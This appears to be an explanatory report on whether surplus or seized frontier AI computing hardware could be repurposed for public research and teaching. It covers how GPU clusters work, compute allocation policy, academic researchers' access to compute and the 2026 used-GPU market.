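# Repurposing Frontier-Scale Computing for Public Research and Education: Allocation, Access and Accountability

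## What frontier-scale computing is and the argument for reusing it

Frontier-scale computing is the use of very large groups of specialised chips to build and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A few technology companies own most of this hardware, and the largest sites can draw as much electricity as a city. Repurposing means shifting the hardware, or time on it, from its original use to public research or teaching. The hardware may be surplus, meaning its owner no longer needs it for its original use, or a state may have taken custody of it.

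### Chips, clusters and GPU-hours

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or study AI models. *Approaches to public compute*, a mapping project by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, divides compute into hardware (the chips), software (the programs that manage data and make the chips usable) and infrastructure (servers, cabling and cooling equipment).

The main chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images, a task that repeats the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. AI models run on the same kind of arithmetic, so GPUs suit them too. People also use "GPU" loosely for AI chips of other designs, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them to a common unit based on the H100, a GPU that the American company NVIDIA released in 2022. *Introducing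 the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the research group Epoch AI, defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100.

A cluster is a set of computers joined by a network, called the interconnect, that is fast enough for them to work on one job. Inside a rack, the cabinet that holds a stack of servers, the interconnect consists of short cables. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* describes a design in which more than 5,000 of these cables carry 130 terabytes per second between GPUs. Beyond the rack, data pass through switches and longer cables, and delays grow. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built to join more than 100,000 GPUs. In that network, the delay between GPUs in different racks is 7 times as long as between GPUs in the same rack. It is 15 times as long between zones of a data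 centre and 30 times as long between buildings.

Research programmes usually award compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. Because the unit measures reserved time rather than work done, an hour counts the same whether the chip is old or new, busy or idle.

### Why linked GPUs can do what separate ones cannot

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the long series of small corrections that gives them useful values. In the simplest arrangement every GPU holds a copy of the model and takes a different share of the training text. It measures the error in the model's predictions and computes, for each parameter, the direction of change that would reduce the error. The full list of these directions is the gradient. The GPUs then average their gradients and correct the parameters:

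θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here θ(t) is the set of parameters at step t, gᵢ is the gradient from GPU i, N is the number of GPUs, and η is a small number that sets the size of the correction. Step t+1 starts from the result of step t, so it cannot begin until all the gradients have arrived. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) gives this constant exchange of gradients as the reason large models are normally trained inside one data centre.

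Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on a public supercomputer named Alps. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main run lasted about three months and used over 6 million GPU-hours, on as many as 4,096 GPUs at a time. A single GPU would need almost 700 years to do the same work, while 10,000 perfectly linked GPUs would need 25 days. Without links, those 10,000 GPUs would still need almost 700 years, because each would be training its own copy of the model and could not use the others' corrections.

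A single GPU does not have enough memory to train a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 140 gigabytes, and training needs several times more for gradients and other working data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore split a large model across several GPUs, which must exchange intermediate results as well as gradients during every training step.

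Ordinary networks are far too slow for this traffic. Training on 4,096 GPUs takes roughly six seconds per step, based on the speeds and batch sizes that Coles and colleagues report. One full gradient is about 140 gigabytes, which would take some 19 minutes to send once over an office connection of one gigabit per second. Even on Alps, whose network was made for scientific computing, communication became the main bottleneck after the engineers had the software running correctly. It took much tuning for 4,096 GPUs to reach about 80 per cent of the speed that perfect scaling would have given.

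Separate GPUs are still useful for jobs that don't have to wait for one another. Ten thousand of them can each serve a different student, test a different small model or clean a different portion of a dataset.

Recent work has also made the boundary less strict. In ordinary training, a single failed or slow chip stalls the whole job. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided Google's chips into groups that train independently. Each group periodically sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and sends the result back without waiting for the rest. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight such groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time. The figure for conventional training was 58 per cent, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Models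 trained in independent groups matched conventionally trained ones at sizes up to 9 billion parameters.

A test more relevant to second-hand hardware mixed two generations of TPU in one training run. The slowest group of chips ran 18 per cent behind the fastest even before the researchers deliberately added further delays, yet the model was as good as one trained with every group waiting for the rest. Google DeepMind (2026) concluded that even older hardware can meaningfully speed up training. However, the model had only 2 billion parameters, and each group was itself a set of tightly linked chips. The method can therefore connect existing clusters, but it cannot make a cluster out of separate GPUs.

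### Training, running and studying a model

Training puts the heaviest load on hardware. Besides a fast interconnect, it needs storage that can feed thousands of chips at once and a way to recover from breakdowns. The Apertus text data filled about 63 terabytes, and Coles and colleagues moved it to solid-state drives after other users' activity on the shared disks made training speed erratic. The team's software also saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, so that a crash would set training back by hours at most.

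Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, differs from training because each user's request is independent of the next, so an operator can spread requests over many small groups of machines. A model too large for one server still needs links between servers, but Si and colleagues note that the messages are small or medium-sized and that prompt delivery matters more than volume. Inference also needs constant internet traffic to reach users, whereas training mostly reads data stored on site. A remote site with a poor connection might therefore suit training but be useless for a public chatbot.

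Researchers can study a model by asking it thousands of test questions, recording its internal values as it computes an answer, or fine-tuning it (training it a little more on a small dataset) to see what changes. Much safety research uses these methods. It aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and resistant to misuse, and includes testing them for dangerous abilities. Researchers need enough memory to hold the model and, for anything beyond asking questions, access to its parameters. Most of these projects need far fewer GPUs than the original training did, although fine-tuning a large model still takes a small cluster.

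Work on Alps was split according to these differences. The newest chips trained Apertus, while a partition of older NVIDIA A100 GPUs prepared the data, evaluated the model and ran it. This is some evidence that ageing hardware remains useful for research after it is no longer used for frontier training, although the A100s were already installed in a working centre with expert staff.

### The present scale

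Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest operating site in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. Amazon owns the site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the AI company Anthropic uses it. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is second at about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so either of the top two could be the larger. Colossus 2 still ranked first by computing capacity in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* that month.

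Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and cost $35.8 billion. Alps, one of Europe's largest systems for open science, has 10,752 GPUs of the H100's generation in its main partition, roughly one per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. In theory, Colossus 2 could complete Apertus's 6 million GPU-hours in under six hours, although no real training job would run so efficiently across so many chips. These comparisons date quickly because the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

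### Machines, running time and sites

Talk of "giving researchers a supercomputer" can refer to three quite different transfers.

An owner can hand over the machines. The recipient then controls them for as long as they last, but has to house, power, repair and staff them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's terms, the servers provide the hardware but only part of the infrastructure, so the recipient has to get the cooling equipment and software elsewhere.

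An owner can instead give others computing time on machines that stay where they are. Companies already do this. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, and Anthropic and the software company Cursor use them alongside it. Epoch AI notes that operators can divide a site among users or run many jobs on it in parallel. On Alps, staff can move servers from one group of users to another without recabling, by changing labels in the management software and reconfiguring the machines. Recipients of computing time don't have to pay for a building. The owner keeps control of the machines, and access ends when the agreement does.

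The third possibility is a site with power and cooling, with or without chips in it. Power can be hard to obtain. To get Colossus 2 running quickly, its developer placed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. Cooling and other overheads add to the power the chips draw. Epoch AI assumes that at peak they add 20 per cent at the biggest cloud companies' sites and 40 per cent elsewhere. A public body with new chips but no grid connection might gain more from an empty hall with power and cooling than from another thousand GPUs.

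Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) consider the same choice for poorer countries in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They think that simply reserving chips for delivery would often work badly, because many recipients lack the electricity, water supply and expertise that a large data centre needs. Helping them build local capacity would take years to show results. For the nearer term, they suggest setting aside part of the existing capacity at subsidised prices, which would transfer running time rather than chips.

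### Allocation as a lever of policy

The policy idea behind repurposing comes from the same work. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments and other authorities can steer AI by changing who receives compute, which they call allocation. If policymakers can tell which people and projects are likely to use AI well, they can direct compute to them and away from others.

Compute suits this purpose better than data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or a program at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so an authority can find large collections of them, count them and block access to them, and only a handful of companies can make them. Compute is also rivalrous, meaning that when one person uses an hour of computing time, nobody else can use that hour. Someone therefore has to choose who gets to use it, and making that choice gives them influence.

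One use of compute allocation is to speed up technologies that reduce risk, such as defensive cybersecurity, so that they arrive before the dangers they guard against. Sastry and colleagues draw this idea from earlier work on "differential technological development". Their standard examples of allocation are government spending on new supercomputers and awards of time on public machines. A more speculative proposal is a government "compute reserve", which would buy most of the newest chips and then resell them or lease time on them at a pace the government chose. The reserve would probably buy the chips at market price rather than seize them.

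Repurposing does the same with machines that somebody has already built and used, or that a state has acquired by other means. The case for new machines does not automatically extend to existing ones, because a government that orders a new supercomputer can choose its location, design and staff, while one that reuses surplus or seized hardware has to take what exists. Sastry and colleagues also say that they differ widely on which of their proposed mechanisms would be desirable at all, and that design details could decide whether a given policy does good or harm.

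### The argument in five premises

Advocates of repurposing argue that owners and governments should move spare or seized hardware, or time on it, to public research and teaching. Their argument has five premises, all of which must be true for the particular stock of hardware being considered.

1. *Spare or seized hardware exists in useful quantity.* This would be false if owners kept old chips busy until they were nearly worthless, or if the available stock were too small, too scattered or too mismatched for the work in view.

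2. *Someone may lawfully hand it over.* Possession is not enough. A lender's claim on the machines, an unfinished court case, a contract with the site's landlord or an export rule could each block a transfer that everyone involved wanted.

3. *A public body can run it for less than the alternatives cost.* Free machines still need electricity, space, repairs and staff, and an old chip may use more power than a new one for the same work. The alternatives include buying new hardware and renting time from a cloud company. The holder could also sell the machines and give researchers the money; Sastry and colleagues point out that many economists see good theoretical reasons to prefer cash to help in kind. If any of these routes gave researchers more computing for the same public expense, the premise would fail.

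4. *Public researchers lack compute and would use it well.* The shortage might turn out to be small, or to concern something else, such as access to the parameters of commercial models. Or the scarce resource might be people. Extra compute does little for a department in which nobody knows how to run a job on a thousand GPUs.

5. *A steward can set shares fairly and check uses.* The steward is the body that holds the resource and answers for it. Its awards might go to the applicants with the best connections, or it might be unable to tell whether a project is doing what its application promised. Academic status is no safeguard here: Sastry and colleagues expect most university and non-profit users to serve the public good, but they warn that poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky research.

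## Access: who can use large-scale computing and what stops the rest

Whether public researchers lack compute (premise 4) depends on what counts as having it. A professor might work at a university that owns a cluster, have a free account with a commercial chatbot and be eligible to apply for time on a national supercomputer, yet still have no way to run a planned experiment.

### Effective access

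A person has effective access to compute when they can run a particular job on suitable hardware in time for the result to matter. That requires permission, enough chips of the right kind, a tolerable queue, software that works on the machine and somebody who knows how to run it, and the work stops if any of these is missing.

Eligibility is only permission to use a machine, and often only permission to apply for time on it. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) counts 87 academic clusters in Germany. Of the 64 universities, 55 have one, compared with 8 of the 38 universities of applied sciences, which focus more on practical teaching. Ten clusters serve only specific research groups, which can exclude students who need a cluster for a thesis. Twelve require most applicants to submit a proposal for peer review, while nine accept a simple request.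 Few institutions state whether teachers may use the machines for courses.

Owning hardware, or a share of it, doesn't guarantee access either. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) describes Bede, a cluster that several universities in northern England pay for jointly. In August 2026, its newest nodes (servers) had more requests than they could handle, while its nodes with V100s, a GPU from 2017, had spare capacity, and the university was urging staff to apply for them. One reason may be that the V100 nodes use an uncommon type of processor, so programs built for ordinary servers won't run on them unchanged. Surplus hardware will often be closer to the V100s than to the newest chips, so demand for new GPUs doesn't prove that researchers would want it.

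A company can give researchers access to its model through an account or credits that pay for queries, which run on the company's own chips. Researchers can then test how the model behaves, but they usually cannot see its parameters or record its internal values. Access to GPUs lets researchers train models whose parameters are public and examine their internals, but it does not give them access to the internals of a commercial model.

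### How much compute researchers have

The most quoted figures come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), an April 2024 survey of what computing academic AI researchers could use for a single project. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, most of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and some complained of waiting two or three days for GPUs. Forty-one per cent could not run one job across several servers, which rules out training large models. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups, so people unhappy with their access to computing may have been more likely to answer.

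Universities that expected steady use had good reason to buy servers rather than rent them, so the lack of cloud budgets is less alarming than it looks. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that owning a server with eight A100s costs under $200,000, while reserving the same machine from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000.

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, used much more powerful hardware in 2025 than in 2020. They moved to newer chips, and more of them used three to eight GPUs at a time. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 13,921 papers from three leading conferences in the field. For each paper that named its hardware, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest set-up by each chip's peak speed. The median rose from about 91 trillion operations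 per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, roughly the peak speed of four A100 GPUs. Only 11.7 per cent of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The academic median is probably lower, because these figures include papers from companies, which tend to report more hardware. The figures also leave out many papers, since only 38.5 per cent gave both the model and the number of GPUs.

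That is a 14-fold gain in five years. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computation used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it grew roughly 4,000-fold over the same five years. The comparison is loose, because the first figure measures hardware speed and the second measures the total work in a training run. Still, researchers could not make up the difference by running their jobs for longer. Companies produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2025, according to *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026).

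Computing access also varies widely between universities, which averages don't show. The cluster at Harvard's Kempner Institute has 1,144 GPUs, 808 of them H100s or the newer H200s, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). The institute started with a $500 million gift from Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. A Yale task force, citing a senior Harvard professor, reported that $150 million of the gift was for computing over 15 years, including engineers' salaries. By contrast, one professor who responded to Khandelwal and colleagues taught at an American liberal arts college that had no cluster, only four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer.

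Even Harvard rations its GPUs: the Kempner Institute gives its own affiliates priority, and its standard limits are 16 GPUs at once per user and 96 per account. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, called demand across the university "essentially infinite", and Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of similar size for everyone at the university. His remark is weak evidence of need, because people usually ask for more of a resource when someone else pays for it. The limits are better evidence, because they prevent any single user from running projects that need hundreds of GPUs for months.

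National systems vary in how well they meet demand. Britain's AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, supported 414 projects at 43 universities in its first phase. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the consultancy London Economics found enough capacity to meet demand in that period, though signs of strain appeared as the government also began giving computing time to start-ups. Australia's supercomputers were already overstretched before AI research added to the load. Academics there are turning to private facilities that may not suit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

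Forecasts of demand deserve more caution. Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that British users of all kinds need 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even 33 billion H100-hours a year would keep nearly four million H100s running continuously, more than three times the estimated capacity of Colossus 2. Technopolis acknowledged that its survey probably over-represented people who already use national facilities.

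### Who uses the shared machines

In the United States, national computers only partly achieve their goal of narrowing the gap between rich and poor universities. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at "R1" universities, the official category for the most research-intensive, made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer cite no source for either figure.

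The shares don't prove that anyone allocated time unfairly, because R1 universities also employ many of the people who do this kind of research. A fair test would compare users with the number of researchers at each type of institution. If the 71 per cent of users at R1 universities took 75 per cent of the time, the average R1 user got only about a fifth more than the average user elsewhere, which suggests that most of the concentration comes from who becomes a user.

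Allen and Taufer think the effort of competing for resources is part of what stops some researchers from getting access. Applicants have to find the programme, write the proposal, plan a budget and report on results. A well-staffed university does much of this work for its researchers, while a lecturer at a teaching college does it alone, between classes. Short deadlines can add to the disadvantage. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million programme for AI in science and set the first deadline about six weeks later, which favoured existing teams.

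Research-intensive universities also differ in how much they spend on computing research. Allen and Taufer compared 146 R1 universities inside and outside EPSCoR, a federal programme for states that win less research money. Median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at universities in EPSCoR states and $14.9 million at the others. Allen and Taufer describe a possible cycle in which support staff help to win grants, and the grants pay for more staff and machines. They suggest that the field investigate this, and their evidence doesn't settle it. If they are right, allocating repurposed GPUs through competitive proposals would mostly help universities that already get computing time this way.

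### What more compute does for research

Premise 4 also requires that researchers would use extra compute well, and publication records are one way to check this. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Nearly all were accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and the rest were rejected by or withdrawn from one of them, ICLR. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

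Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. Papers that used more GPUs had slightly more citations, and Hao and colleagues found a stronger link with total processing speed than with the number of GPUs. Rejected ICLR papers used less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily.

These correlations can't show that extra GPUs cause better research. A rich laboratory has more chips, but also more staff, better-known authors and wider networks, any of which could bring citations. The hardware data are also incomplete, since only 16.5 per cent of the papers gave the number of GPUs. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's answer, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than the paper mentioned. Most seriously, a study of papers leaves out projects that never started for lack of hardware, which are the ones repurposed compute would be meant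 to make possible.

Chen and colleagues removed some of these confounders by adjusting for year, conference and topic. After this adjustment, ten times more GPU capability was associated with a citation ranking about 3.5 percentage points higher among papers of the same year and topic. GPU capability explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variation between papers. In 2020–2023, the 20 per cent of papers with the most hardware accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of reported capability but only 27 to 32 per cent of citations.

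A steward should therefore not expect a large award to turn an ordinary project into an influential one. If most influential papers come from groups with modest hardware, spreading compute among many such groups may produce more good work than giving one group a very large share. But citations are a poor measure of some public benefits, such as a well-taught course or a safety test that finds nothing wrong.

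### Between the award and the first job

Researchers who win AI access from a programme don't always get to use it, because their university must also authorise the work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls the distance between the programme's award and the university's authorisation the "authorization gap". The university may need to review the contract, check the service's security, and decide which data researchers can use and whether students may take part, and sometimes nobody knows who should make these decisions.

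Lavinda examined the public terms of ten programmes that offered AI access to academics in September 2026. Each programme was classified in two separate readings, both assisted by AI models. Lavinda found only three hidden requirements for applicants' institutions across all ten programmes, having expected many. The terms were clear about who could apply but vague about what came next. Six programmes didn't state how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about use or results. For eight or nine, the terms left it unclear whether a successful applicant could start the intended work without further action by the university. That count is uncertain because it includes doubtful cases and the two readings agreed on only half of the programmes.

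An AI company granted Lavinda's research team at a US university 25 accounts. University policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda did so, proposed to use only public or unrestricted information, and asked whether supervised students could join. The IT system issued a ticket number, but the university had given no substantive reply after 18 days and still hadn't when the paper came out. This is a single case, told by the person whose request stalled, so it shows that such delays happen but not how common they are.

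Most of the ten programmes offered model accounts or credits. Lavinda classed only one, the pilot of the US national AI research resource, as a compute allocation, and its path from award to use was unclear in both readings. Researchers could have similar trouble using GPU-hours if their university has to approve moving data to an outside machine. If the award has an end date, the hours can expire while the researcher waits.

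Lavinda proposes that programmes record what share of awards are ever used, how long it takes for use to begin, whether the university has approved the work and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days. A programme that counts only awards would record Lavinda's 25 accounts as a success.

### Whether something else is scarcer

Some researchers doubt that compute is the main shortage. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of US AI researchers that received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, with about two-thirds of the complete ones from academics. Ninety per cent of respondents rated talent or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to their most significant project, and 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. Asked what they would spend the extra money on first if their budget doubled, 52 per cent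 chose researchers or engineers and about a fifth chose compute. Respondents also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

In an interview with AIhub, a website about AI research, Gelles and colleagues suggested that academics without much compute had already chosen fields and projects that didn't need it. More compute could still be useful to these academics, or to the next generation, despite their low level of concern. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they were short of compute.

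The survey also predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Hao and colleagues found that foundation-model papers grew from 2 per cent of accepted papers at the eight conferences they studied in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2024. Researchers who could manage without a cluster in 2022 may now work on models that need one.

Gelles and colleagues also found that the people most worried about compute were those who already used the most, and that the heaviest academic users were the most worried of all. The finding's age does not weaken it. If a steward simply offers free GPU-hours, these researchers will probably be the first to apply, and the gap between heavy and light users could widen.

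A lack of skills is a barrier even where machines are available. SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources*, from a British research-computing project, describes the use of large shared systems for AI as "surprisingly low". Its evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests a plausible cause, which is that most training material from AI vendors is written for people who have a machine to themselves and full administrative control of it, neither of which is true on a shared cluster. Researchers who learned on a single workstation often buy another one, which then sits idle much of the time.

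Lack of access to data or models can also be the main obstacle. Klosowski gives the example of a hospital that has records that could help researchers study a rare condition, but also has good reasons to keep them on its own systems. Free time on a distant cluster won't help unless the hospital finds a way to take part without releasing the records. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Llama models most, and Meta publishes the parameters of those models, so closed models are a smaller problem than they might seem. Researchers working with Llama can use additional computing time immediately.

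On this evidence, premise 4 holds best for groups whose experiments already need more than one server. These groups have skilled people and jobs waiting to run, but are limited in what they can run. A larger number of groups have designed their research to fit on a few GPUs. For them, the evidence supports only half of the premise, because they have little compute but would gain little from extra computing hours without time and technical help.

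### A small college with 10,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a public programme awards 10,000 GPU-hours to a small college with one lecturer interested in language models and no research-computing staff. This is a generous amount, enough to run one GPU for almost 14 months, or 16 GPUs (Harvard's limit for a single user) for 26 days.

Someone still has to run the jobs. The lecturer needs an account, software that works on the shared machine and a way to move the data there. Each job needs a script to request GPUs and must then wait in a queue. If a job crashes overnight and hasn't been set to save its progress, the computing hours it used are wasted.

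Inexperienced users also need more computing time for the same job. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on four A100s. Training would take 41 days (about 3,900 GPU-hours) with the default settings and 18 days (about 1,700 GPU-hours) with the best combination of speed and memory settings they found. The college's award would cover only two training runs with the default settings, but five with the best ones.

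The programme could give the college's computing hours to a stronger applicant. Harvard's Kempner cluster could use them up in under nine hours, probably on good research. But if every programme did this, colleges without computing staff would never get the practice they need to become good applicants. Pairing the college with a large university would get its jobs running sooner, but Allen and Taufer worry that such arrangements leave weaker institutions as permanent junior partners.

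A better award would start with a few hundred GPU-hours and part of an engineer's time, perhaps shared among several colleges. ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on many US research computers, already approves small requests for first projects quickly. The steward could lend the remaining hours to other users until the lecturer's first jobs had run, then release them to the lecturer.

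## Surplus: when computing hardware is spare and who decides

Premise 1 requires a useful quantity of spare or seized hardware. Hardware is "surplus" once its owner no longer needs it for its original use, so a cluster becomes surplus when a company stops training models on it, even if the company plans to rent it out the next day.

Whether a surplus cluster is also spare depends on its opportunity cost, which is what the owner gives up by not putting it to its best alternative use. If the cluster still earns rent, it isn't spare. At the rents of November 2026, an H100 in constant use brings in about $27,000 a year and uses roughly $1,000 of electricity, so a company that gives the chip to a university loses most of the difference.

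### How hardware falls out of use

| Condition | What has happened | Who decides what comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | The owner has switched the machines off for good | The owner, or a lender with a claim on them |
| Idle | The machines are on, but nobody is using some of their time | The operator, or a customer who has reserved the time |
| Unsold | A manufacturer or cloud company has chips or hours on offer and no buyer | The seller |
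| Stranded | The chips lack power, or the site lacks customers | The owner, within the limits of its loans and its grid connection |
| Bankrupt-estate | The owner cannot pay its debts | The creditors and whoever administers the insolvency |

Idle time is the cheapest of these to give away, because nobody can store an unused hour and sell it later. Bede, the cluster that universities in northern England share, had idle hours on its V100 nodes in August 2026. Such hours are spare only until someone submits a paid job, so the recipient has to accept interruptions.

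Unsold capacity was scarce in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

Stranded hardware is harder to measure. In *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports that Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that handles used electronics, argues that operators should plan a machine's next use before they first install it, or valuable equipment may sit idle. Re-Teck would profit from such planning, but it would also help public recipients, who need time to find a building and a power supply.

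Bankruptcy could release much larger amounts. In October 2026, The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* described investors' worries about "neoclouds", young companies that borrow heavily to buy GPUs and rent them out. If one fails, its lenders have a claim on the hardware before any university does. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to xAI (now SpaceXAI) from June 2025. If the company defaults, the lenders may take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster and rent it to other AI companies until they have their money back. The cluster would then remain in commercial use and would not be spare.

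Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects that when neoclouds fail, the lasting value will be in sites that already have power, and stronger companies will buy the GPUs at a discount. If that happens, a public body could also bid, but it would have to pay for the hardware and have the cash ready at short notice.

### The used-GPU market in 2026

For two years the market seemed to be moving in favour of repurposing. The price of renting an H100 at short notice fell by about 57 per cent between late 2023 and October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis data that Feeley cites. Most observers expected further steep falls when NVIDIA's next generation of chips, Blackwell, arrived. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (Standard Mobile Company, April 2026) still described a flood of used hardware. It put replacement cycles at under three years, down from five, and the price of a used A100 at $2,800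 to $4,500, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. The company sells second-hand equipment, so it had a reason to exaggerate the supply.

Rents have since risen sharply. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), puts the H100's rent in November at about $3.11 an hour, up almost 60 per cent in a year. CoreWeave, a large GPU rental company, said its prices for the A100 and H100 generations had risen by 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter. Its chief executive said customers were signing contracts that would outlast the chips' depreciation period, so customers will still have a claim on the chips' hours after the company has fully written them off.

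Resale prices also suggest that GPUs are holding their value. *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware news site HardverFokusz.hu, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data. Used A100s and H100s were keeping more of their value than expected, and B200s, a Blackwell model, were selling for 158 per cent of their original price. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a GPU lasts at least eight years, though NVIDIA benefits if customers believe that. James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) reports that the crackdown tripled the black-market price of five-year-old A100 servers in China to as much as $82,000.

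The boom may not last. H100 rents were still below their September 2024 level, and 星島日報 reports one argument that tighter credit explains part of the rise. Lenders had begun to lend less against chips, so would-be buyers rented instead. Used GPU prices are also poor data. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that its published prices are not records of completed sales and can't support conclusions about the whole market.

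Limited power might lead an owner to remove chips that still earn good money. Suppose an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A gigawatt would then run about 714,000 of them and bring in $19 billion a year at November's rent. HardverFokusz.hu, reporting on SpaceX's quarterly results, gives revenue of $40 billion a year per gigawatt of AI capacity. If that figure is roughly right, an owner who cannot get more electricity gains by replacing the H100s. The owner would then sell the old chips to a buyer with spare power, unless it had a reason not to.

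Such buyers now have a marketplace. Compute Exchange, which already brokered GPU rentals, opened a service for used H100s and A100s in July. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, by the company's account. Its chief executive, Carmen Li, also founded Silicon Data, so she has a stake in both the trading and some of the most quoted prices. Easier trading makes it simpler for a university to buy a used cluster, but it also lets every owner quickly find out how much money they would forgo by donating one.

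### What 9,600 old GPUs could do

In October 2026 a company called Core 4 Solutions offered a complete A100 cluster on eBay for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes 300 racks of decommissioned equipment with 9,600 GPUs and 4,200 processors. Each GPU server holds eight A100s and a terabyte of memory, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *AI szuperszámítógépet árulnak az eBay-en* (2026), and the sale includes fast network cards. The price is about $6,200 per GPU, or $50,000 for every eight GPUs, but it is only an asking price. Eleven people were watching the listing at the time, which did not commit them to buying.

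An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Real training jobs reach perhaps 40 per cent of that. The time the cluster would need for 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a 2025 California law treats a model as "frontier", is:

10²⁶ / (9,600 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 970 days

That is more than two and a half years without interruption. McNulty cites a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year for modern data-centre GPUs, which would mean replacing about 860 of them each year. By the time the run finished, developers elsewhere would have moved on to newer models several times.

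The eBay cluster looks far more useful if the goal is to train a public model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, the fragment of text that a model processes as a unit. Apertus, the Swiss model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which required about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, the eBay cluster could do that in about two months. If the cluster were shared among users instead, they would have access to more than eight times as many GPUs as Harvard's Kempner Institute has, although most of Harvard's are newer and faster.

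A second calculation shows why old hardware will always look small beside new. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. Fifty-four months contain six such periods, so the chips sold in a quarter 54 months ago had this share of the computing power in today's quarterly sales:

(1/2)^(54/9) = (1/2)⁶ = 1/64

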